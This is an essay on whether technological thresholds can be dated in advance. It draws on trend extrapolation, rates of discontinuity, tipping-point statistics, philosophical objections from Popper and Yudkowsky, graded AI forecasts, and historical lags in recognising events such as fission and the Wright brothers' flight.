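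Chess also shows that a steady trend can be reliable up to one level but not beyond it. Ratings have a ceiling because no player can do better than perfect play. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) cites research by Ken Regan that puts the ceiling at around 3600, when the strongest program was already at about 3500. At the old rate of 50 points a year, programs would have reached the ceiling in about two years. The ceiling made no difference to Levy because the human champion was some 800 points below it. But extending the same line to 4000 would have given a meaningless date, because that rating is above the ceiling.

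### The first Earth-like planet

In *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet* (2010), Samuel Arbesman, who studies how science grows, and the astronomer Gregory Laughlin tried to predict the date of a discovery instead of an invention. They first had to construct a quantity to measure. They gave each of 370 known planets outside the solar system a habitability score between 0 and 1, with Earth scoring 1, by multiplying three numbers, two for surface temperature at different points of the planet's orbit and one for mass. They then took the best score from each year's discoveries, fitted an S-shaped curve to those scores, and read off when the curve would reach 1.

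To estimate the uncertainty, they fitted the curve again 10,000 times, each time to 370 planets drawn at random from the list, allowing repeats. The median date was early May 2011. Two thirds of the runs gave a date before the end of 2013, three quarters by 2020, and 95% by 2264.

The best planet then known scored about 0.01, and most scored 0 because the formula drops very steeply outside the acceptable range. The researchers were therefore extending a curve from near the bottom of the scale to the top with almost no data in between. In the sample run they print, the curve climbs from 1% to 99% in about four months. They say the fits were extremely sensitive to the starting values they gave the computer. When they narrowed the acceptable range of temperatures, the predicted date moved to May 2010, which had already passed when the paper came out that September. They suggested a margin of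 a month either way, although their own 10,000 runs support a margin of years on the late side.

Nobody announced such a planet in May 2011. In 2014 astronomers announced Kepler-186f, which is about the size of Earth and orbits where water could be liquid, but they have not measured its mass. In 2016 they announced Proxima Centauri b, which has a mass of at least about 1.3 Earths. If Proxima Centauri b counts, the median date was five years too early, and the 2016 announcement falls well within the range of the runs but far outside the suggested month.

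Arbesman and Laughlin's forecast had a clear threshold, though only because they had defined it themselves. Its weak points were the score, which had barely begun to rise, and the assumption that the search would continue as before. NASA's Kepler space telescope had just started finding planets by a different method. When Arbesman and Laughlin repeated the analysis using only planets found by that method, they got no definite date.

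### How often trends break

Each of these forecasts would have failed if the trend had suddenly jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, tries to find out how often that happens. It measures a jump by how many years early the new level arrived:

size of jump = (new level − last level) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last level

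Suppose the record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, five years have brought 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

The group examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and one of at least a century in 15. Many of the earlier trends were too irregular to extrapolate confidently, so the researchers also judged by eye whether each jump stood out clearly. Ten events qualified as both large and robust, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the Pyramid of Djoser. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump.

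These figures overstate how often trends break in general, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It describes its result as a loose upper bound. To avoid this problem, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had had a big discontinuity. He then guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. He put the chance of a discontinuity in an arbitrary technology at about 0.1% a year. Although his sample is better than AI Impacts', his measurements are less reliable because he relied mostly on encyclopaedia articles and his own impression.

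At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump during a 6.6-year forecast is less than 1%. But a jump of five years, which is too small for either count to include, would also ruin a forecast that short. A stall is as bad as a jump for dating a threshold, and neither AI Impacts nor anyone else has counted stalls. After the Egyptian pyramids, nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built a taller structure, so a forecaster who had extended the pyramid builders' progress would have been wrong by millennia.

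Some jumps in one trend come from smooth progress in another. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress. Grace points out that an unpowered projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to get that far, several times faster than any aircraft of the time, so rockets could not enter the record gradually. Someone plotting rocket speeds, which were rising faster than aircraft speeds, could have predicted the jump and its approximate size. Similarly, aircraft had been getting faster since 1903 but didn't enter the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one could fly far enough.

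Other jumps left no such trace. Explosives had become only about four times as powerful in a thousand years before the atomic bomb, which was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. A plot of explosive power would have shown no sign of this jump, although Fermi's readings had shown by the end of 1942 that a chain reaction was possible. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 a ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. The supposed limit was a mistake in the theory or in how people had read it, unlike the real limit that perfect play puts on chess ratings. A forecaster who trusted the theoretical limit would have said that the threshold could never be crossed.

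According to AI Impacts, chess ratings had no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. That is part of the reason Levy's line came so close, though he could not have known in 1986 that no such jump would occur.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

When the level of a threshold is unknown, ecologists and climate scientists can look for slowing recovery as a sign that a system is approaching it. Some systems, such as lakes and ice sheets, can absorb pressure for a long time and then change state abruptly. In many models of such systems, recovery from small disturbances slows as the tipping point approaches. Fermi's pile behaved this way too. When a control rod was one centimetre from its critical position, the neutron level took about four hours to adjust.

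Suppose a system returns to normal at a rate λ per year while random disturbances of size σ keep knocking it about. In the simplest model,

variance = σ² / (2λ)

correlation between one year and the next = e^(−λ)

As λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance grows fivefold and the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. A forecaster can estimate both from a record of ordinary fluctuations, without knowing where the tipping point is. If λ is falling steadily, the forecaster can extend the line to zero and read off a date.

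In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north towards Europe, would collapse. Their estimate was around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation go back only to 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute.

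The next year Maya Ben-Yami and three colleagues published *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They applied the same method to other temperature records and other ways of inferring the circulation from them, and got dates ranging from 2050 to 8065. One problem is that early ships measured the temperature in few places, and researchers have filled the gaps by calculation, which changes the variance and correlation that the method depends on. The method also assumes that λ will continue to fall at the same rate, and that no large random disturbance will tip the system before λ reaches zero. Ben-Yami and her colleagues concluded that even if a part of the Earth system is approaching a tipping point, the historical records can't reliably date it.

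## The case against advance dating and the record of dated forecasts

Better temperature records might one day let climate scientists date a tipping point in the Atlantic currents. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that no amount of evidence could let anyone date a new idea in advance, because anyone able to predict the idea would already have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion from historical cases in which even the people who made great inventions failed to see them coming. We can check both arguments against the many dated forecasts that have now come due.

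### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper set out his argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which attacks theories that claim to have found laws of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarizes the argument as follows. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history, and no theory of historical development can provide a scientific basis for predicting it.

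The argument depends on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". His reason, according to Mises Wire, is that if we could predict future knowledge, we would already have it. Naimisha Forest gives the example of the internet, which would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 if someone then had clearly understood how it would work. Popper found this reasoning convincing but did not consider it a proof. He said he had proved the narrower claim that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

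*Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, summarises MacIntyre's version as the claim that nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because predicting it would have meant inventing it. MacIntyre called this "radical conceptual innovation" and listed it among four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The other three are that people cannot predict some of their own actions, that social life resembles a game in which each player's move depends on the others', and that some events happen by pure chance.

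Both philosophers are right that nobody can spell out a discovery before making it. A mathematician who could write out next year's proof today would already have the proof. But to date an event, a forecaster only has to identify it. In 1986 David Levy didn't know how Deep Blue would work, yet he dated its victory over the world chess champion to within three years. Similarly, before the wheel was invented, someone who couldn't have described it could still have predicted that people would find a way for two men to move a load that then took ten.

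The Human Genome Project is a harder case for Popper, because its leaders successfully predicted when they would acquire a piece of scientific knowledge. In 1990 they planned to read the whole sequence of human DNA within fifteen years. They could estimate the date without knowing the sequence because they knew roughly how long it was and could estimate how fast sequencing machines would improve. In April 2003 they announced that they had finished, two years early. About 8% was still missing, and other researchers filled most of that gap only in 2022, so the accuracy of the forecast depends on what counts as finished.

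The argument is much stronger when nobody can describe the event, even by its effects. Before Röntgen, physicists were not looking for rays that would photograph bones, so no one could have asked when they would find them. The argument also has force when the event is easy to describe but depends on a step nobody has thought of yet, as powered flight did when Hiram Maxim still lacked a light enough engine. Such a step is a serious problem for a forecaster who adds up the time needed for each remaining step, but less serious for one who extends a trend. The trend already includes the effects of past surprises, though the forecaster has to assume that new ones will keep arriving at about the same rate.

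Popper's proof about predictors also doesn't rule out dated forecasts. Its conclusion is that a predictor cannot work out its own results in advance, but an outsider could still give a 30% chance that someone will solve a problem within ten years. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that a development will follow under certain conditions. He said that he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. Because the growth of knowledge influences when an invention appears, he would probably have objected to advance dating, but his reasoning supports only an objection to describing the invention in full beforehand.

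In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre had argued more broadly that scientific explanation is bound to fail in the social sciences because it requires a kind of predictability that their subject matter lacks. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, replying that if MacIntyre were correct there could never be any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought its argument did not need unpredictability. In his view, many human events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves is part of what makes those events what they are.

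Taylor's point is a bigger problem for AGI forecasts than the wheel example is. Whether a machine counts as generally intelligent depends partly on what people mean by intelligence at the time, and that meaning may change as machines improve. A forecaster could predict every future test score correctly and still be wrong about when people would say AGI had arrived.

### Yudkowsky's argument from history

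In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to the work. People tend to say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something. The problem looks the same to them whether the invention is fifty years off or two, so their estimate is very weak evidence of when it will arrive.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why experts make this mistake. An invention's date depends on the best knowledge in the field, but most forecasters have only average knowledge and may not know what the leading project has found. Experts also tend to judge the remaining work by how hard it would be with their present tools. By his rough estimate, one computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier. He concluded that people can rarely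 predict timing confidently more than a year or two ahead. He thought a good forecaster would say AGI could come tomorrow or in several decades, so he was not claiming it was near.

Yudkowsky's first example is Wilbur Wright, who guessed in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. We know this from Wilbur himself, who told an audience in Paris in 1908 and added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He was recalling the guess seven years later and may have embellished it for his audience, but the circumstances fit. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than the published tables led them to expect. That autumn they tested small model wings in a wind tunnel and found out why, and the glider they built using the results flew well in 1902. By then Wilbur probably no longer thought flight was fifty years away. His estimate was badly wrong two years before the first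 flight, but he had good reason for confidence a year before it, which agrees with Yudkowsky's account.

The second example, Enrico Fermi, is weaker. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before the Chicago pile ran, Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard. Early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Nobody had yet shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases extra neutrons, though several groups did within weeks. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi's estimate wasn't necessarily a misjudgment, and he wasn't predicting a date. Szilard had patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction in the mid-1930s and took the possibility much more seriously, so at least one person close to the work anticipated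 it.

Yudkowsky also recalls that in 1940 Fermi put useful nuclear power fifty years away, but says he has lost the reference. He also mentions Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, although nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford wrongly assumed that physicists would never find a better way to release the energy than bombarding atoms with particles, as they did at the time. His remark is a good example of judging the future by present tools, but he wasn't close to success when he made it.

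### What a good forecaster would have said

Even when the quotations are accurate, they don't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly. If a technology that hasn't yet arrived has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is always 50 years, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who knew this rate exactly would say "fifty years on average" every year, including the year before the technology arrived.

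The probability that such a technology arrives within two years of the forecast is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%. Of a hundred such technologies, about four will arrive within two years and make the forecaster look foolish. Hardly anyone will remember the same forecast about the other 96. To tell whether experts are too pessimistic or merely uncertain, we would need the forecasts for all hundred, but Yudkowsky's examples come only from the technologies that arrived.

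His list also leaves out cases in which experts expected success too soon. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but there is still no commercial fusion power station. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. With these forecasts included, the record no longer suggests that technology usually arrives sooner than experts think. It does support Yudkowsky's view that expert estimates need very wide margins, because experts have been wrong by decades in both directions.

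Yudkowsky's limit of one or two years is too strict for technologies with a measured trend. Levy forecast eight years ahead and the genome project's leaders fifteen, and neither relied on a feeling about how hard the problem was. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to people who have only that feeling, and in 2017 he thought this described most experts who were confident that AGI was either near or far.

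He tested this at a conference by asking a panel of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, short sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50–60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80–90% within two years. A program reached about 70% within months. The forecast seems to have been right, but only narrowly, since language models scored around 90% later in 2019.

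Yudkowsky's other evidence was a survey of 352 machine learning researchers led by Katja Grace. The researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 44 years, but those asked a similar question about automating every occupation gave an even chance only after 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap to mean that people were guessing at numbers they couldn't estimate. The survey's design may explain part of the gap. The occupations group had first dated the automation of four particular jobs and then of one they expected to be automated especially late, so they could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. The two answers still can't both be right, but the order of the questions may have caused more of the difference than guesswork did.

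### Whether anyone would notice the signs

Yudkowsky wanted above all to persuade people not to wait for a clear sign before preparing for AGI. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm. In an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that an alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He argued that no result in AI could do the same, because experts could always dispute what it meant.

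Grace replied in 2021 that fire alarms are the wrong model for public discussion of AI. She argued that people act on many dangers without an alarm, and that evidence can persuade them gradually, without a single event that makes worry acceptable. She seems right that people can act without an alarm, but her reply doesn't settle whether thresholds can be dated in advance. A society could take AI seriously in good time without knowing when a threshold would come, or could ignore a forecast that turned out to be exact.

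### Reviews of old forecasts

Scoring every forecast on an old list avoids the bias of picking only memorable quotations. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were both right and on time. For computers and communications the figure was about 80%, which Albright attributed to steady trends in the underlying technology.

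Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found the same pattern in 2018, when they had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and those about gathering and processing information were significantly better than those about technologies with physical effects. Both reviews give some reason to trust forecasts about computing more than others. For AI, that reason applies most to the parts that depend on computing power, and less to thresholds that also need robots, factories or power stations.

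But a high score on a list like Kahn and Wiener's doesn't require much skill at dating. A forecast that a technology will arrive "by 2000" counts as correct whether it arrives in 1970 or 1999. Suppose each technology on a list arrives at random, with an average wait of 20 years. The chance that it arrives within 33 years is 1 − e^(−33/20), or 81%. A forecaster who knew which technologies were coming and their average wait, but nothing more about when each would arrive, would do as well as Kahn and Wiener did on computers.

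In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts are over ten years or more. He found little he could use. Most old forecasts were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and it was often unclear how hard the forecasters had tried. There was also usually no baseline, such as a simple rule, to compare their accuracy with. He concluded that we know very little about how well people can forecast that far ahead. This is a problem both for those who say long-range dating is impossible and for those who say it works, because both need a good record of attempts.

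### The Media Lab

*Timing Technology*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, examines forecasts made at the MIT Media Lab, led by Nicholas Negroponte. The writer Stewart Brand visited the lab in the 1980s and published a book in 1988 about what its members were building and what they expected. Gwern read the book about three decades later and found their expectations remarkably accurate. Much of what they described had become part of ordinary life by the 1990s and 2000s.

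Yet hardly any of the people in Brand's book became rich from these ideas. In Gwern's account, they usually started a few years too early or too late, and somebody else made the money. The smartphone comes up repeatedly in the book, because the researchers realised how much a pocket-sized computer would change. General Magic, a company founded around the same time, had almost the same plan for small, networked touchscreen devices. Smartphones took off only in the second half of the 2000s, and most of the profits went to Apple and Google.

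Forecasters who followed the phone market closely also had trouble with the timing. *Timing Technology* quotes a 2013 interview with an analyst who had expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" before adoption suddenly rose. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, so the forecast was about three years early, an error similar to Levy's. That would be a good forecast for many purposes, but a company with enough cash for eighteen months would have gone bankrupt waiting.

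Virtual reality took much longer. The idea dates from the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus and sold it to Facebook in 2014 for over two billion dollars, said that someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007, or for about $500 in 2008. If he is right, the last prerequisite arrived several years before anyone took advantage of it, though he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as the person who noticed. Far fewer people use headsets than phones even now, so 1990s forecasts that virtual reality would become an everyday technology have not clearly been right about what would happen, let alone when.

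Gwern concludes that forecasts are largely useless to a company founder, who has to invest everything at one moment, but more useful to a research funder, who can support many ideas and return to old failures when conditions have changed. This seems sound, but the evidence for the Media Lab's accuracy is one reader's impression. Gwern doesn't count the predictions that failed, and hindsight makes it easy to recognise a smartphone in a vague description from thirty years ago. Scoring all the predictions might give a result closer to Albright's.

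### AI forecasts that have come due

Recent AI forecasts are better evidence because many include probabilities and deadlines. They have been wrong in both directions. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a computer would need perhaps another ten years to beat a top player. AlphaGo did it in 2016, so he was about eight years too pessimistic.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, estimated various risks and technical milestones. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Before the tournament, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. AI reached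 that score in July 2025, earlier than any of them expected. Yudkowsky, who doubted that anyone could date such things, came closest.

Events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast was unreasonable. But we can still compare forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave. The specialists gave the Olympiad result 8.6%, so it favours them over the superforecasters by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. The institute also asked about three standard tests of AI systems. The superforecasters gave probabilities between 7% and 20% to scores as high as the systems had reached by mid-2025, and the specialists gave between 21% and 44%. All four results favour the specialists, but they aren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind them.

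The institute also runs a newer panel of experts, and in 2026 it concluded from recent test results that its median expert still expected too little progress. Forecasters with excellent short-range records in politics and economics evidently do not predict AI as well, and specialist knowledge has only partly compensated.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI advances extremely fast, made the opposite error. Early the next year, its team graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years (2/0.65 = 3.1). People are usually lenient when they grade themselves, but the team still reported that its predictions had been too fast.

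Forecasters' errors therefore depend heavily on who they are. The tournament's superforecasters, who had done well in the past by expecting slow change, predicted too little. *AI 2027* was written because its forecasters expected rapid change, and it predicted too much. Averaging the two groups' forecasts might have given better results, but nobody knew beforehand how to weight them.

### Rival readings of technological history

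In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace such differences more to beliefs about history than to technical knowledge. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who think AI will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Some transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, regard the change as certain, while others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call it likely. Some skeptics are willing to forecast the distant future but expect slower growth. Others distrust long forecasts altogether, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

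The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that nobody can settle these questions scientifically, although every forecast of transformative AI assumes answers to them.

Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis draw different forecasts from the same history. Kurzweil thinks that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but that a steeper curve always replaces it, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks that progress as a whole is an S-curve and that we are somewhere near the middle. Kurzweil has replied that they simply disagree about how long the curve will take to level off.

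The mathematics explains why data have not ended the dispute. An S-curve with a ceiling K has the formula

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the year in which it reaches half the ceiling. In the early years this is almost the same as the exponential curve K × e^(r(t − t₀)). When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, a difference that is easily lost in noisy data. If the quantity was doubling every year at the start, it is then only about three years from half the ceiling. By the time the two curves are easy to tell apart, a forecaster has very little warning left.

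Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production into a law of accelerating progress, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest it would become "a straight line to infinity". In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of people online to settle at about 72%, though he said the forecast was only notional. In the United States the share is now around 92% and still rising, according to Fisher and Severini. Adams overestimated growth and Modis underestimated it, and both chose a type of curve before seeing what it would predict from the data.

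Economic evidence has not settled the matter either. One study that Fisher and Severini cite found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, a country would have to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress steady. Skeptics take this as a sign that progress will slow, but a transformationalist can accept the figure and answer that AI will supply the extra effort.

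Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that reach decades ahead, but they go too far in claiming that evidence can't resolve any of the disagreement. The Olympiad odds and the grading of *AI 2027* tested how well people with different expectations could forecast a trend over one to three years, and neither camp did well. Such results can't settle what will happen by 2050, but they should change how much confidence each camp has in its own projections.

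A forecast of AI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can also change the date of the event it predicts. A company that believes AGI is near may spend more to reach it before its rivals, and the rivals may then do the same. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. This is the game-like unpredictability that MacIntyre described. A forecast can also delay an invention if it alarms governments enough that they restrict the work.

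## How long a crossed threshold takes to be recognised

Nobody can score a forecast until people agree on whether the event has happened. When Garry Kasparov resigned the last game of his match against Deep Blue in May 1997, everyone watching knew at once that the computer had won the match. For other events, agreement has taken years or decades. The recognition lag is the time between the crossing of a threshold and general agreement that it has been crossed. It can arise because nobody understands what has happened, because the effects are slow to appear, or because people disagree about what would count as crossing the threshold.

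### Fission in Rome, 1934

In the spring of 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced several new radioactive substances, one with a half-life of about 13 minutes. Chemical tests showed that this substance was not uranium or any of the elements a little lighter, so the group suggested that it might be element 93, heavier than any known element. Some of the uranium nuclei had actually split, and much of the radioactivity came from fragments about half as heavy. The group had not tested for such light elements because every nuclear reaction then known removed only a small piece of the nucleus.

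That September, the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi should have ruled out all the known elements, and suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She did no experiment to support this, and physicists thought it implausible. When Edoardo Amaldi, a member of Fermi's group, later looked for energetic particles coming out of the uranium, he covered it with aluminium foil to block its natural radiation, which also blocked the fragments of split nuclei.

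Fermi received the Nobel Prize on 10 December 1938, partly for the supposed new elements. Later that month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, among the products, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. Niels Bohr announced the news in Washington on 26 January 1939, and several American laboratories confirmed it within days. Fission had gone unrecognised for four and a half years, but was confirmed within weeks of being correctly explained. A physicist predicting in 1936 when someone would first split the uranium nucleus would have given a future date for something that had already happened.

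### The flight that few newspapers reported

The Wright brothers knew what they had achieved on 17 December 1903, but hardly anyone else found out. Five local people watched the day's four flights, and no reporter was there. The longest flight lasted 59 seconds, which the brothers' telegram home to Dayton gave as 57. Their elder brother Lorin took the news to a journalist, Frank Tunison. By the family's account, Tunison replied that 57 minutes might have been worth reporting, but not 57 seconds. A Virginia newspaper printed a story the next day, but it wrongly reported a flight of three miles.

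The Wrights invited reporters to a trial near Dayton in May 1904, but the machine failed to fly properly. After that they mostly avoided publicity because they were waiting for a patent. By October 1905 they had flown 24 miles without landing. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the reports, arguing in part that American journalists would surely have found out about anything so sensational. Their flights were generally accepted as real only after August 1908, when Wilbur flew before a crowd near Le Mans in France.

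This lag was about as long as the one for fission, although the inventors understood their result and could have demonstrated it much sooner. None of the three causes quite explains it, because the main obstacle was that so few people had seen the evidence.

### Electric motors in factories

Electric lighting, by contrast, was visible to the public as soon as Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. But electric power took about forty years to affect factory productivity. "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half.

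Even factories that bought motors gained little at first. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant rebuilding the factory, and few owners would scrap a building that still worked.

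Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing finally rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, compared with the previous decade. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for roughly half of the rise. He was responding to a puzzle of the 1980s, when companies were buying large numbers of computers but productivity was growing slowly.

People who said in 1900 that electricity had not made factories much more productive were right. Most of the delay came from the productivity gains themselves arriving late, so better observers would not have shortened it much. We should count this as a recognition lag only if we define the threshold as the first practical power system. If we define it as an economy-wide effect, nobody had crossed it by 1900.

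### Naming the Industrial Revolution

People living through the Industrial Revolution could see the mills and engines but had no agreed name for the change as a whole. A French diplomat wrote of an "industrial revolution" in 1799, and Friedrich Engels used the term in 1845. It became common in English only after 1884, when lectures by the historian Arnold Toynbee, who dated the change from about 1760, were published. As late as 1817, the economist David Ricardo still expected growth to slow and eventually stop as farmers ran out of good land.

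Historians still disagree about when Britain's industrial revolution began. Walt Rostow put the country's "take-off" between 1783 and 1802, while John Nef argued for an earlier industrial revolution between 1540 and 1640, based on coal and large workshops. Others think the change was too gradual to call a revolution. They disagree partly about the facts, since national output before the nineteenth century has to be reconstructed from scattered records. But even a perfect record of output would not settle the date, because historians also disagree about what counts as the start. The spinning machines and Watt's engine date from the 1760s and 1770s, whereas average income didn't grow quickly until well into the nineteenth century.

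### Why the date looks obvious afterwards

Once people know how a story ended, they tend to think they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975. He gave students a short description of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group the result, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, judging only from the events described.

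Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those who had been told the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figure was 21% among students who didn't know the result and 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The students also changed their minds about which facts in the description mattered. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

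This makes Noddack's suggestion look more convincing now than it did in 1934, when it was one speculation among many and had no experiment behind it. It also makes people's memories poor evidence of what they expected. To find out whether anyone foresaw a threshold, we need forecasts written down before it was crossed.

### What growth statistics can detect

For a threshold defined by its effect on the economy, the size of the effect largely determines how soon statisticians can detect it. Suppose an economy has grown by 2% a year on average, and that growth in individual years varies around the average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One year, the average rises to 3%. After n years at the new rate, the standard error of the new average is 2/√n points. To make the one-point rise equal to two standard errors, we need

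2 × 2/√n = 1, so n = 16 years

In general, with a standard deviation of s and a rise of d points, n = (2s/d)². If growth rises to 30%, d is 28, and a single year's figure is expected to be 14 standard errors above the old average. Even if growth became five times as variable, that figure would still be expected to be 2.8 standard errors above the old average.

The 16-year result is based on the assumptions that the change is sudden and permanent, good and bad years come independently, the variation stays the same, and the published figures are accurate. It also depends on the statisticians knowing the old average exactly and knowing which year to start counting from. The table shows what happens if they have to estimate the old average from 50 earlier years.

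| Growth after the change | Years needed, old average known | Years needed, old average estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 64 | Never |
| 3% | 16 | 24 |
| 4% | 4 | 5 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |

A rise to 2.5% never qualifies because two standard errors of the old average alone come to 0.57 points, more than the rise itself.

Sixteen years is optimistic for two other reasons. By then the expected rise only equals two standard errors, so there is about an even chance that the measured rise will be smaller than that. An 80% chance of detecting the rise takes 32 years. Good years also tend to follow good years, and if the correlation between one year and the next is 0.3, the 16 years become about 30.

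The same arithmetic suggests why the British could have missed their own acceleration, though this depends on which growth estimates are right. Nicholas Crafts estimated in 1985 that income per head grew by about 0.17% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.52% from 1800 to 1830. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that rise would have taken about 130 years to detect, even if someone had been compiling national accounts. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated in 1962 that growth rose from 0.52% to 1.61%, which would have taken about 14 years to detect.

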